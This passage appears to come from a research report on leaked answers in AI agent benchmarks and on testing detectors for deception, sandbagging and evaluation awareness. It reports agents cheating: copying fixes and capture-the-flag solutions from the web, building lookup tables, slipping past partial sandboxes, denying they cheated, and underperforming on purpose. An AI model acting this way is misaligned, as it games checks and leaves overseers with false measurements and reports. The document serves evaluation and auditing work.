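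Of the 147 environments, 60 returned some form of the reference answer to the model. Most often it appeared in the feedback after an attempt, in extra data attached to a tool's output, or in an error message meant to help the agent try again. The coding environment SWE-rebench V2 listed every hidden test by name and showed whether it had passed. These leaks were not visible in the prompts because they appeared only after the agent had acted.

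In other environments, the solution was in the container. In 519 of the 2,698 tasks in one coding set, the finished code was still on the project's main branch. SWE-smith, which creates tasks by inserting bugs into working programs, left the bugs as uncommitted changes, so comparing the files with the last commit revealed both the bug and its fix.

Agents often found another source of answers after researchers removed one. After Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from a set called OpenSWE, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit fetched the project or the fix from the code-hosting site GitHub. Those 24 sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42. The average over all 66 was about 0.24, almost five times the average for sessions without a download. This comparison is less reliable than the SWE-Bench Pro experiment because the agents themselves chose whether to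 use the web. If fixes were easier to find online for easier tasks, the difference would overstate the effect of the leak.

Sometimes an agent can generate the answers with a tool it needs for another purpose. In one environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and were given an existing compiler for part of the work. One agent ran the existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the results in a lookup table. It scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. The grader altered the test programs to catch such tables, but the changes were superficial, and the table still matched all 518 altered programs.

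These leaks occurred in training, so they didn't directly inflate a published test score, but they rewarded agents for finding answers instead of working them out. A model trained this way might search harder for answers in later tests, although the audit did not check this. More searching would raise u even in a test whose own leaks had not changed.

### Hindsight in a betting task

For forecasting and trading tasks, Zarov and colleagues treat any data dated after the agent's first decision as a leak, much like the "no time machine" rule. This is harder to enforce for information the model remembers from training, which an agent can use to "predict" the past even though it is not in the environment.

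In an environment for betting on past cricket matches, agents won 61.8% of their bets, while well-calibrated market odds implied a 57.5% win rate for such bets. The excess of 4.3 percentage points is consistent with the model having memorized some results from its training data, which would be training contamination, not a leak in the input. This is weak evidence of memorization, because a skilled bettor could also beat the market and the audit does not give the number of bets. The gap would be about two standard errors from zero with 500 bets and about six with 5,000. The larger sample would make luck an implausible explanation but would not rule out skill.

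An insurance simulator with the same problem slightly altered the historical storms so that a model could not recognize the season. This is harder with a cricket match, because changing the teams or the score could make the real odds meaningless.

### How often leaks affect scores on different benchmarks

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined the records of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They counted a run only if the records showed that the test had exposed a shortcut and that the resulting score overstated the ability being tested. They therefore excluded runs in which an agent opened a hidden file but did not use it. Their counts also include faulty graders, so the rates they report cover more than label leakage.

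| Benchmark | Runs with a misleading score, out of those examined |
|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 331 of 494 (67.0%) |
| AutoLab | 24 of 36 (66.7%) |
| SWE-bench Verified* | 23 of 106 (21.7%) |
| SWE-bench Pro* | 14 of 130 (10.8%) |
| FrontierSWE | 4 of 42 (9.5%) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual* | 8 of 85 (9.4%) |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 9 of 104 (8.7%) |
| Terminal-Bench* | 4 of 52 (7.7%) |
| WildClawBench* | 6 of 105 (5.7%) |
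| DeepSWE | 5 of 111 (4.5%) |
| Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 3 of 300 (1.0%) |
| MLS-Bench Lite and four internal test sets | 0 of 820 |

The asterisks mark samples that Shao and colleagues chose because the runs looked suspicious, so those percentages do not estimate how common the problem is on the whole benchmark.

The Frontier Science figure is also easy to misread, because it covers only runs that passed. Two models made 960 attempts at these science problems and passed 494 times. Of those passes, 331 were misleading, mostly because the agent found the paper the problem was based on and copied its solution. That leaves 163 passes without a detected shortcut, or 17% of all attempts, compared with an observed pass rate of 51%. The pass rate without leaks probably lies between these figures, because some of the agents that copied could have solved the problem themselves.

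A language model made these judgements. It missed 9 of 38 cases of copying that people had identified by hand and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions, so the true share of misleading passes could be higher than 67%.

In five individual cases, scores with and without a shortcut differed by 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are not benchmark averages. The largest difference involved no leaked answer and came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. Another, 0.835, came from feedback that let agents reconstruct the hidden target.

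One of the five cases shows that the order of the variables in a dataset can reveal the answer. The task was to work out which variables cause which others, and the program that generated the data listed causes before their effects. Considering only earlier variables as possible causes raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. Shao and colleagues constructed this case to test their audit, so it shows that such a leak is possible but not that agents commonly exploit it.

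In Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average, and the remaining runs scored 0.403. This difference of 0.447 may overstate the effect of finding the paper because, as in the OpenSWE audit, runs were not randomly assigned to the two groups. An agent persistent enough to find the paper may also have been better at the task.

A few of the cases are borderline label leakage. In an AutoLab task, the agent had to design an efficient sorting procedure. It submitted the best one already published and received full marks. The records show no independent search for a design, so the agent may have remembered the published one. This would be training contamination, which cutting off the web would not prevent.

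### Cheating in dangerous-capability tests

Government evaluators have found agents getting answers in the same ways in tests of hacking ability. CAISI used AI reviewers to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating, and people confirmed the successful cases. One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 "capture-the-flag" exercises in which a hacker must break into a system to find a secret string, the flag. The exercises come from past competitions, and many have published walkthroughs. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in three cases by using a flag or walkthrough it found online, and OpenAI's older model o3 did so once. Agents also found a solution string in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left within reach.

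Such successes made up at least 0.3% of the Cybench runs. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses past bugs from real software, o3 looked up a later version of the code in two successful runs, and the rate across models was at least 0.1%. Claude Opus 4 viewed later versions in a project's history, but CAISI found no case where it saw the actual fix. Successful cheating was more common, at 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a known flaw. That cheating was grader gaming, because the agents crashed the server by other means.

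These rates are low, but CAISI found many more attempts than successes. Every model in its Cybench data tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. The counts cover only models released in 2025 or earlier.

The evaluator METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) had reported similar behaviour in January 2025 in tests of software development and AI research. In the *Background* to its own cases, CAISI quotes METR as observing that models gained access to "an existing implementation or answer that's used to check their work". Some of the models also modified the tests or the scoring code. CAISI also reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers with search tools. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

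In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating in cyber evaluations had attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. That rate is not directly comparable with CAISI's 0.3% from a year earlier, because CAISI counted only successful solutions, while AISI counted any action outside the rules of the task. AISI also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Evaluators therefore need a record of the agent's actions as well as its own account.

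A partly closed network may be no safer than an open one if the model can still reach the site that holds the answers. The security company Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on cybersecurity tasks. Paganini (2026) writes in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* that most sites were blocked but GitHub was not. The model downloaded the benchmark's official files from there and read the solutions. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, people dispute how much of this reflects the model's behaviour and how much the configuration of the test. Either way, a score earned by copying solutions from the answer file is not evidence of hacking ability.

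### A setup error in a cyber range

Some unintended advantages don't give away the answer. Suppose evaluators test a model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. A setup error gives the model more initial access than they intended, and the model then takes over the whole network without human help.

The evaluators could still learn something from this result. If the model had to find new flaws to take over the network, the extra access let it skip some early steps but did not provide a complete solution, whereas a walkthrough would have.

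How much the error matters depends on the claim. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, sets out two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Discovering new flaws on the range would be relevant to this, whatever access the model started with. The other is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a general goal. The result would be weaker evidence of this, because the extra access replaced steps that the model would have to complete itself.

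The evaluators could also give an older model the same extra access. If that model failed, the access alone was not enough to succeed. It would be better to rerun the first model with only the intended access, for the same reason that the cleaned containers were informative in SWE-Bench Pro.

### When finding an answer is a legitimate ability

One could object that an agent that finds the answer has shown a useful ability, since programmers and criminals also look things up. If a model can discover how to attack a system by searching the web, a test that forbids searching could understate the danger. AISI has this concern, and it left internet access on in cyber tests in July 2026 because a capable human attacker would have it, according to its account of a security incident during those tests.

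The objection is right if the answer would also be available in the situation the test represents, and if the score is used to support a claim about ability that includes looking up the answer. Whether these conditions are met depends on what the agent found.

| What the agent finds | What the test is meant to show | Is it legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| The target software's source code or manual | Whether the model can find a flaw | Yes, if a real attacker could get it too |
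| A published attack on a known flaw | Whether the model can break into systems that nobody has updated | Yes; attackers can use the same publication |
| The same published attack | Whether the model can develop an attack on a newly discovered flaw | No; nobody would have published one yet |
| A walkthrough of the exercise | Whether the model can break into an unfamiliar network | No; real networks have no walkthrough |
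| The later fix for a software bug | Whether the model can repair a new bug | No; the fix would not exist yet |

A single list of forbidden websites cannot identify leaks in every test, because the same page can be a legitimate input to one test and a leak in another, as the second and third rows show. Similarly, a ventilator record could be legitimate for one medical forecast and not for another.

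CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* applies this reasoning to the instructions for CVE-Bench. The old instructions limited agents to the information they were given. The new ones let them download the target software's source code, as human researchers would, but still forbid them to look up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline, while its cyber tests allow agents to install software and visit selected sites.

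CAISI judges validity by what the evaluator intended, not by whether the agent knowingly broke a rule. An agent that wasn't told not to search may have done nothing wrong, but its score still isn't evidence that it can solve the task unaided. Unclear rules also make comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended scores lower than one that takes the shortcut.

An agent that finds a shortcut by noticing an unexpected gap in its test environment has shown an ability relevant to whether developers can contain it. Evaluators should record this in a separate test or score. If they add it to the hacking score, readers cannot tell whether a rise means that models have become better at attacking networks or at finding answer files.

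When both abilities matter, the evaluator can run the test twice, once with the web access a real attacker would have and once without the published solutions. For Qwen3-Coder Next, the SWE-Bench Pro scores for repairing code would be 58% when the model can copy a fix and 43% when it can't. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with new bugs needs the 43% figure.

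## Tests for deception, sandbagging and test awareness

When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, their answers were unreliable. Developers therefore want a detector that can tell when a model is lying, regardless of what the model says about itself. Researchers are building similar detectors for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and evaluation awareness (recognizing that one is being tested).

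To test such a detector, researchers collect and label two kinds of transcript, such as honest and deceptive ones. They then score either a probe that reads the model's activations or a second language model that reads the text. Clear cases of spontaneous deception are scarce, so researchers usually produce the deceptive transcripts themselves, and their method can show in the input.

| Where the label enters | One class | The other class | What the detector may learn instead |
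|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Researchers told the model to lie | Researchers told it to be honest | To recognise the instruction |
| Topic | Questions about a secret the model hides | Questions about anything else | To recognise the subject |
| Format | Benchmark questions with lettered options | Chat messages from real users | To recognise the layout |
| Fine-tuning | A model trained to underperform | An untouched model | To recognise recent training |

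### A word count that matches the probe

Suppose a researcher has 200 deceptive transcripts, which all begin with an instruction to deceive the user, and 200 honest ones, which all begin with an instruction to be truthful. A probe separates the two sets with an AUROC of 0.99. The researcher then fits a classifier that uses only word counts. "Deceive" occurs in every deceptive transcript and no honest one, so the classifier gives it a large weight and reaches an AUROC of 1.00. The probe's score is therefore no evidence that it detects anything about lying inside the model.

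A language model computes its activations at each word from all the words before it, so the stored activations can still contain information about the instruction after the researcher deletes it from the text. Suppose the word classifier drops to 0.80 after the deletion, while the probe, applied to the stored activations, stays at 0.99. The probe could still be detecting the instruction. The researcher could run the model again on the shortened transcripts, but then nothing in the transcript would prompt the false statement, and the state the probe was meant to detect might be gone too.

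A better design is to tell the model to lie about dates and be truthful about places in half the conversations, and to do the reverse in the other half. Then neither the instruction nor the topic alone reveals the label, although a detector that combined them could still infer it.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison with text into a rule. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats two baselines, which are always guessing the commoner class and a classifier that sees only the prompt's text. The measure is

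gain = best probe accuracy − accuracy of the stronger baseline

This gain can make the probe look better than it is. Choosing the best of many layers gives the probe an advantage, and a word count ignores word order, so the probe may score higher only because it captures meaning that any competent reader would get from the same text. A language model that reads the transcript is a stricter baseline.

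A classifier that uses only word frequencies can score almost as well as a probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests one on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On responses from Gemma-3-12B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 for questions of fact and 0.91 for questions of opinion, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 0.88 and 0.84, which was 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns also detected toxic text and jailbreaks, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98.

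*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the design of the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) explains 70.6% of the variance in their performance. This doesn't prove a leak, since some prompts may give the probe a clearer example of deception. But a probe's score is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts produced it.

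### Why the labels are uncertain

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack the labelled examples needed to test a detector for strategic deception. A system deceives strategically when it tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector requires transcripts that are certainly deceptive in this sense and others that are certainly honest, and labelling them depends on knowing what the model believes and wants.

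A model trained to give wrong answers to a user called Alice may be acting on reflex, with no aim of misleading her. A model given an invented scenario may be writing fiction rather than trying to deceive. In one prompt from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, beginning "I snap to attention", and then gave a false assurance. MASK would label this reply dishonest, even though the model may have been playing a role rather than lying.

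A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere, in which case labelling it a lie would be a mistake.

Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and find each useful but incomplete. One is to label a response deceptive when the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. They accept this as sound for current models, but it labels all unstated deception as honest. A detector that reads the same reasoning can also score well by spotting the stated plan, because the label is a function of the input, as it was for the organ scores in intensive care. Another workaround is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Evaluators then don't have to establish intent, but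 they still have to establish what the model believes.

Uncertain labels and leaky inputs are separate faults, but trying to fix the first can lead to the second. An explicit instruction to lie makes it nearly certain that the model will say something false, but it also puts a clue to the label in the transcript.

### From instructed lies to trained ones

In *Did you lie?*, an AISI study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lies that models told on instruction with lies they had learned in training. To produce the trained lies, they fine-tuned two versions of Qwen into 13 models, each with a hidden behaviour that it denies when asked. Some, for example, treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. To check that these models had learned to assume a gender, they set tasks such as translating into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. The models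 assumed the trained gender in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer.

The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.50.

| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained | AUROC, instructed → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
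| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 other questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The missing instruction explains at most part of the fall. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make the models keep the gender secret, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still had near-chance balanced accuracy, so both apparently fail on this kind of lie even with an instruction present. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its fall probably comes from the training.

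The Apollo probe's fall is also partly due to its threshold, which was set on ordinary chat. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold no longer separated them. A faulty threshold also affected an earlier study, which reported that a probe of this type caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues got 73.2% after correcting the code that set the threshold.

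A judge model that read the whole transcript, including the reasoning, did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had used the reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs and discarded conversations that showed no clear sign of them. This selected for lies that are visible in the text the judge reads, so they call its result partly an artefact.

The topic of a question could also have leaked the label. The gender models lied about gender and answered honestly about things like age or hair colour, so a classifier trained on these questions could have learned to detect the topic instead of the lying. The detectors in the table could not have done this, because they were trained on other material, such as questions about which country a city is in.

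### What the FIBS probes detect

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with larger probes and more varied training data. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, from simple questions to deception games and long agent sessions. The lies contradict either a well-known fact or something established earlier in the transcript, so the label doesn't depend on guessing a particular model's beliefs. An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

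About three-quarters of the transcripts end with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the label describes the reply.

| Earlier answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | Yes | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

Neither an instruction to lie at the start of the transcript nor the word "yes" determines the label, so the detector has to relate the reply to what came before. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the two labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages. To score a transcript, they often run the probe once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No", then subtract one score from the other. This cancels anything that the context adds equally to both scores.

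The probes were tested on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, an instruction to carry out a hidden side task. The probes' best AUROCs were 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. The gap was wider at a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more side-task steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3.

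The text monitors did not see the agent's system prompt. If the probes' activations still carried the instruction to pursue the side task, the probes had information that the monitors lacked. This could help only to a limited extent, because the agent's steps before it begins the side task count as harmless even though it has already received the instruction. By the source formula given earlier, if a fifth of the harmless steps came from such runs, a probe that only recognised the instruction would have an AUROC of 0.90. It could reach 0.987 only if that share were below 3%.

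An experiment on hidden goals answers the sceptics more directly. Two fine-tuned models both deny having the same goal, but only one is lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, so a word count can't separate them. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the label coincides with which model produced the activations, so some trace of each model's training could in principle explain the result.

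A second test keeps the model fixed and compares its denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it doesn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for a model trained to underperform in maths. A probe couldn't get these scores by recognising the model, but it could pass both tests by responding to any subject on which a model was specially trained.

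Results from one of the eight models make that explanation less likely. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but not to free users, and to deny this goal. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The weights and the subject are the same in both cases, so the probe is not reacting to a permanent mark of training. It may still be reacting to whatever triggers the trained behaviour.

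The probes were not needed to get this information, since comparing the probabilities each model gave to admitting and denying the lie produced a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, against 0.908 for the probes. The score for the maths model rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the transcript included an example of its hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not believed it had the goal until then. But the example also puts evidence of the lie in the text, where an ordinary reader could find it.

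*Telling FIBS* thus weakens one of the sceptics' worries, that detectors trained on simple lies may not work on lies that the text alone cannot reveal. It leaves the question of strategic deception open. Hollinsworth and colleagues set intent aside, and the agents and hidden goals in their tests came from instructions and training. They also kept only the hidden-goal lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's reasoning, which probably excluded less clear cases.

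### Traces of fine-tuning in test models

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training leaves a recognisable mark. They examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. They then translated this difference into related words, and separately added it to the model's activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on false baking facts, the difference translated into words about cookery, and adding it made the model answer unrelated requests with recipes.

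An AI agent that received these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models, with 50 questions, did so for 39%. The first agent also worked out most of the specifics for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

This method needs the original model for comparison, which a deception probe does not use. It therefore shows that fine-tuning leaves traces, but not that any published probe relied on them. Still, a researcher who compares models fine-tuned to lie with honest models that were not fine-tuned can't tell whether a detector has found the lying or the fine-tuning.

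Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data mostly removed the traces, and even a tenth as much unrelated text reduced them substantially. In some models, the mixing also weakened the behaviour the researchers wanted to instil.

### AISI's sandbagging games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that AISI and its partners designed so that fine-tuning would not reveal which models were sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. The two sandbaggers performed below their ability unless the input contained a password, which let the red team prove that they had the ability. The red team also altered the three benign models. Two of these had harmless trained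 quirks, such as using too many double negatives, and one sandbagger shared a quirk with a benign model. The blue team could not compare the five models with one another.

The table shows the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging. In the first phase, the team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second phase, it could also train the models.

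| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model benign would have got three right. Using the probabilities to rank the models gives an AUROC of 0.33 in the first phase and 0.58 in the second, but each figure is based on only six pairs of one benign and one non-benign model.

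An earlier trial game suggests how much the controls matter. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused none of the benign models, which had no such distracting quirks. But the sandbaggers were also easier to spot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quirks.

Probes would have done somewhat better than the blue team's judgement. They gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but the team didn't trust the scores enough to rely on them. After the game, Taylor and colleagues compared Cedar's scores with and without the password. The scores were higher when Cedar was sandbagging, both among questions it got right and among those it got wrong. Because the weights and tasks were the same, a general trace of fine-tuning can't explain the difference. The probes failed this test on Oak, and double negatives caused false positives on both Oak and Baobab.

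The most useful technique was to train a model on one correct worked example from the test and see how far its score rose. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The blue team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises, the only test where Oak sandbagged, so Taylor and colleagues confirmed the result for Oak only after the game. The technique also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, so a rise alone doesn't prove sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can use the score after training whether or not the model was sandbagging.

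### Does the probe recognise a test or a format?

Research on evaluation awareness has the same problem with labels and sources. Test prompts usually come from benchmarks and deployment prompts from logs of real chats, and the two look different for many reasons.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained their preferred probe on pairs of examples that asked whether the model knew it was in a test and gave opposite answers. On a separate set of test and deployment prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584 and a count of special characters gave 0.598, so they concluded that the probe had found something meaningful. But these baselines are weak because neither uses the words in the prompt. They also chose the best of 80 layers by its score on the same prompts,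 which raises the result somewhat.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied the format of prompts separately from their purpose. It used four sets of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B: benchmark questions, chat messages from real users, the same kind of chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like casual chat. Devbunova trained the standard probe on only the first two sets, matched for length, and a second probe on all four. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

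| Prompts | Correct answer | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a benchmark | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's balanced accuracy is 99.4% on the two familiar sets but 2.8%, far worse than guessing, on the two sets where format and purpose do not match. The probe had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark. Rewriting user messages in a formal tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

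The rewriting introduced a new leak, because some rewritten prompts included an answer. Removing those answers raised the share classified as tests from 55–70% to about 94%, so the leak had hidden part of the effect.

Devbunova seems too generous in concluding from the second probe's success that a probe can learn the real distinction between tests and deployment when format no longer gives it away. Both deployment sets come from the same collection of user chats, and neither test set does, so the probe could succeed by detecting which prompts come from that collection. The casual lines are also a doubtful stand-in for a test, since an opening line of dialogue contains no task. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests.

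Larger models may rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether prompts were tests and had a judge sort the reasons they gave. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial details such as made-up names. In models near 12 billion, about 60% did, and most of the rest involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the question. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but an analysis of which words influenced the answers in two of the models was consistent with this shift. The most influential 5% of words accounted for about 70% of the effect in the smaller model and 45% in the larger.

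In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models they probed (7 to 49 billion parameters). Their test prompts came from MASK and their deployment prompts from real chats, so topic and format still differed between the classes. They also added the probe's direction to the activations of four models, which made the models talk more about being evaluated. This is some evidence that the direction represents more than layout. But they built the direction from prompts that mention "an AI evaluator", so adding it may simply have activated that concept.

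### When looking like a test makes a model seem safer

Recognisable tests create a second kind of leak. The leaks discussed so far help a detector, but this one gives information to the model under test, which may behave well because the prompt looks like a test. In an alignment evaluation, good behaviour is the correct answer, so recognising the test gives the model a hint about how to answer.

Let r be the share of test prompts that the model recognises as tests, h₀ its rate of harmful behaviour when it doesn't recognise one, and h₁ its rate when it does. Then

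measured harm = (1 − r) × h₀ + r × h₁

If r = 0.8, h₀ = 10% and h₁ = 2%, the measured harm rate is 3.6%. If real use never looks like a test, the true rate is 10%, so the test underestimates it by almost two-thirds.

Some safety tests seem easy to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues' probe classified 37% of the prompts in one deception dataset as tests, 81% and 94% in two others, and 100% in a scenario about insider trading. Format may explain part of this, as it did in Devbunova's study. Smith and colleagues instead asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would be most likely to write a given prompt. It very often named an AI safety researcher for MASK prompts, but rarely for prompts from real applications.

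Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much a cue about deployment changes the score of a model told to sandbag on a capability test. Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.6% of 1,000 WMDP questions correctly when it tried, and 15.6% when told to sandbag. The second score is so far below the chance level of 25% that the model must know many of the right answers in order to avoid them. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, which puts the score at about 51%. The questions were the same, so the difference came from what the prompt told the model about its situation. The experiment doesn't show that the model would sandbag without an instruction, or that it behaves more safely in tests.

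In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this leak makes a model look less dangerous than it is, while an answer left in a file has the opposite effect. A test can contain both leaks, so a plausible score may result from two errors that partly cancel.

Evaluators can't rely on models to say when they have recognised a test. In Heidari and colleagues' study, at least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK prompts showed no sign of recognising one, and the probe's scores hardly predicted which responses showed such signs. Frequent remarks about testing are more informative. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

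Rewriting the prompts helps to some extent. Singh and Chaudhary took 200 prompts that their models confidently classified as tests and had an editor model replace the telltale wording. On average, 48% of the classifications changed from test to deployment. They measured what the models said about the prompts, not whether the models behaved differently.

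## How to audit a safety benchmark for leakage

Rewriting a prompt removes only the cues that someone has already noticed. To find the rest, an auditor needs several checks, because each misses leaks that another can catch. The procedure below starts with steps that need only the benchmark's files and documents. Reruns take more resources, so they come later, when the auditor has specific suspicions to test.

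| Step | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses | A case it would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the prediction time | Someone who knows how people will use the system | Inputs that would be missing or pointless in real use | Inputs nobody has thought of | Blood-pressure drugs in a model for finding unnoticed hypertension |
| 2. List every part of the input, with its origin and time | The files, tools, error messages and web access of the test as it actually runs | Late records and stored answers | Cues inside a legitimate input, such as its wording | Later versions of the code in SWE-Bench Pro's containers |
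| 3. Look for inputs that enter the label rule | The rule, or enough data to recover it with the two-step test | Labels computed from the input | Clues that are not part of the rule | Bilirubin in the model of the liver score |
| 4. Run simple baselines without the essential input | A cheap model and the chance level | Cues in wording, length or source | Cues that work only together with the removed part | The longest-option rule on WMDP's biology questions |
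| 5. Shuffle the labels and rerun the whole pipeline | Code that runs from raw data to final score | Labels that processing copies into the input | Proxies already in the raw data | Target encoding before the split into training and test data |
| 6. Remove or mask a suspected leak and rerun the same items | A suspect and a second run | The size of the inflation | Leaks nobody suspects | Mechanical ventilation in the intensive-care forecast |
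| 7. Read transcripts of successes | Full records of what the agent did | Answers the agent found along the way | Answers it used without leaving a trace | Copied solutions in Frontier Science |
| 8. Repeat on fresh items or in live use | New items, or a trial with the alarms hidden | Faults in how the builder assembled the old items | Leaks that the same methods put into the new items | The record-length leak in the Duke sepsis network |

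If the benchmark merges several datasets, the auditor should also leave out each source in turn at step 4.

### Writing down the claim and the inputs

The claim has to be specific enough for an auditor to decide whether each input is legitimate. For example, the claim "The model can break into a company network that nobody has written about, given only the network's address" rules out a published walkthrough, while "The model is good at hacking" is too vague to determine whether the walkthrough is allowed.

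Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) give a good example of the list of inputs in *AppSci-Bench*, a test of whether AI models can build AI agents for businesses. Their inventory names each container in the test, the folders it can open and the phase in which it runs. It also covers routes that are easy to overlook. The agent could have left behind a background process that reached the evaluation data using an address it already had, so they stop the agent's container before starting the evaluation environment. They also give the agent access to its own log files individually, not to the whole folder, because the name of another log would reveal that the customer it interviews is a simulator.

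Every task must pass four gates before any scored run. First, a program searches everything the agent could see for suspicious strings, and a person reads each hit in context. Second, the builders must fix any real leaks. The other two gates check that the agent does not recognize the public benchmark a task came from, and that no file reveals requirements the agent should learn by questioning the customer.

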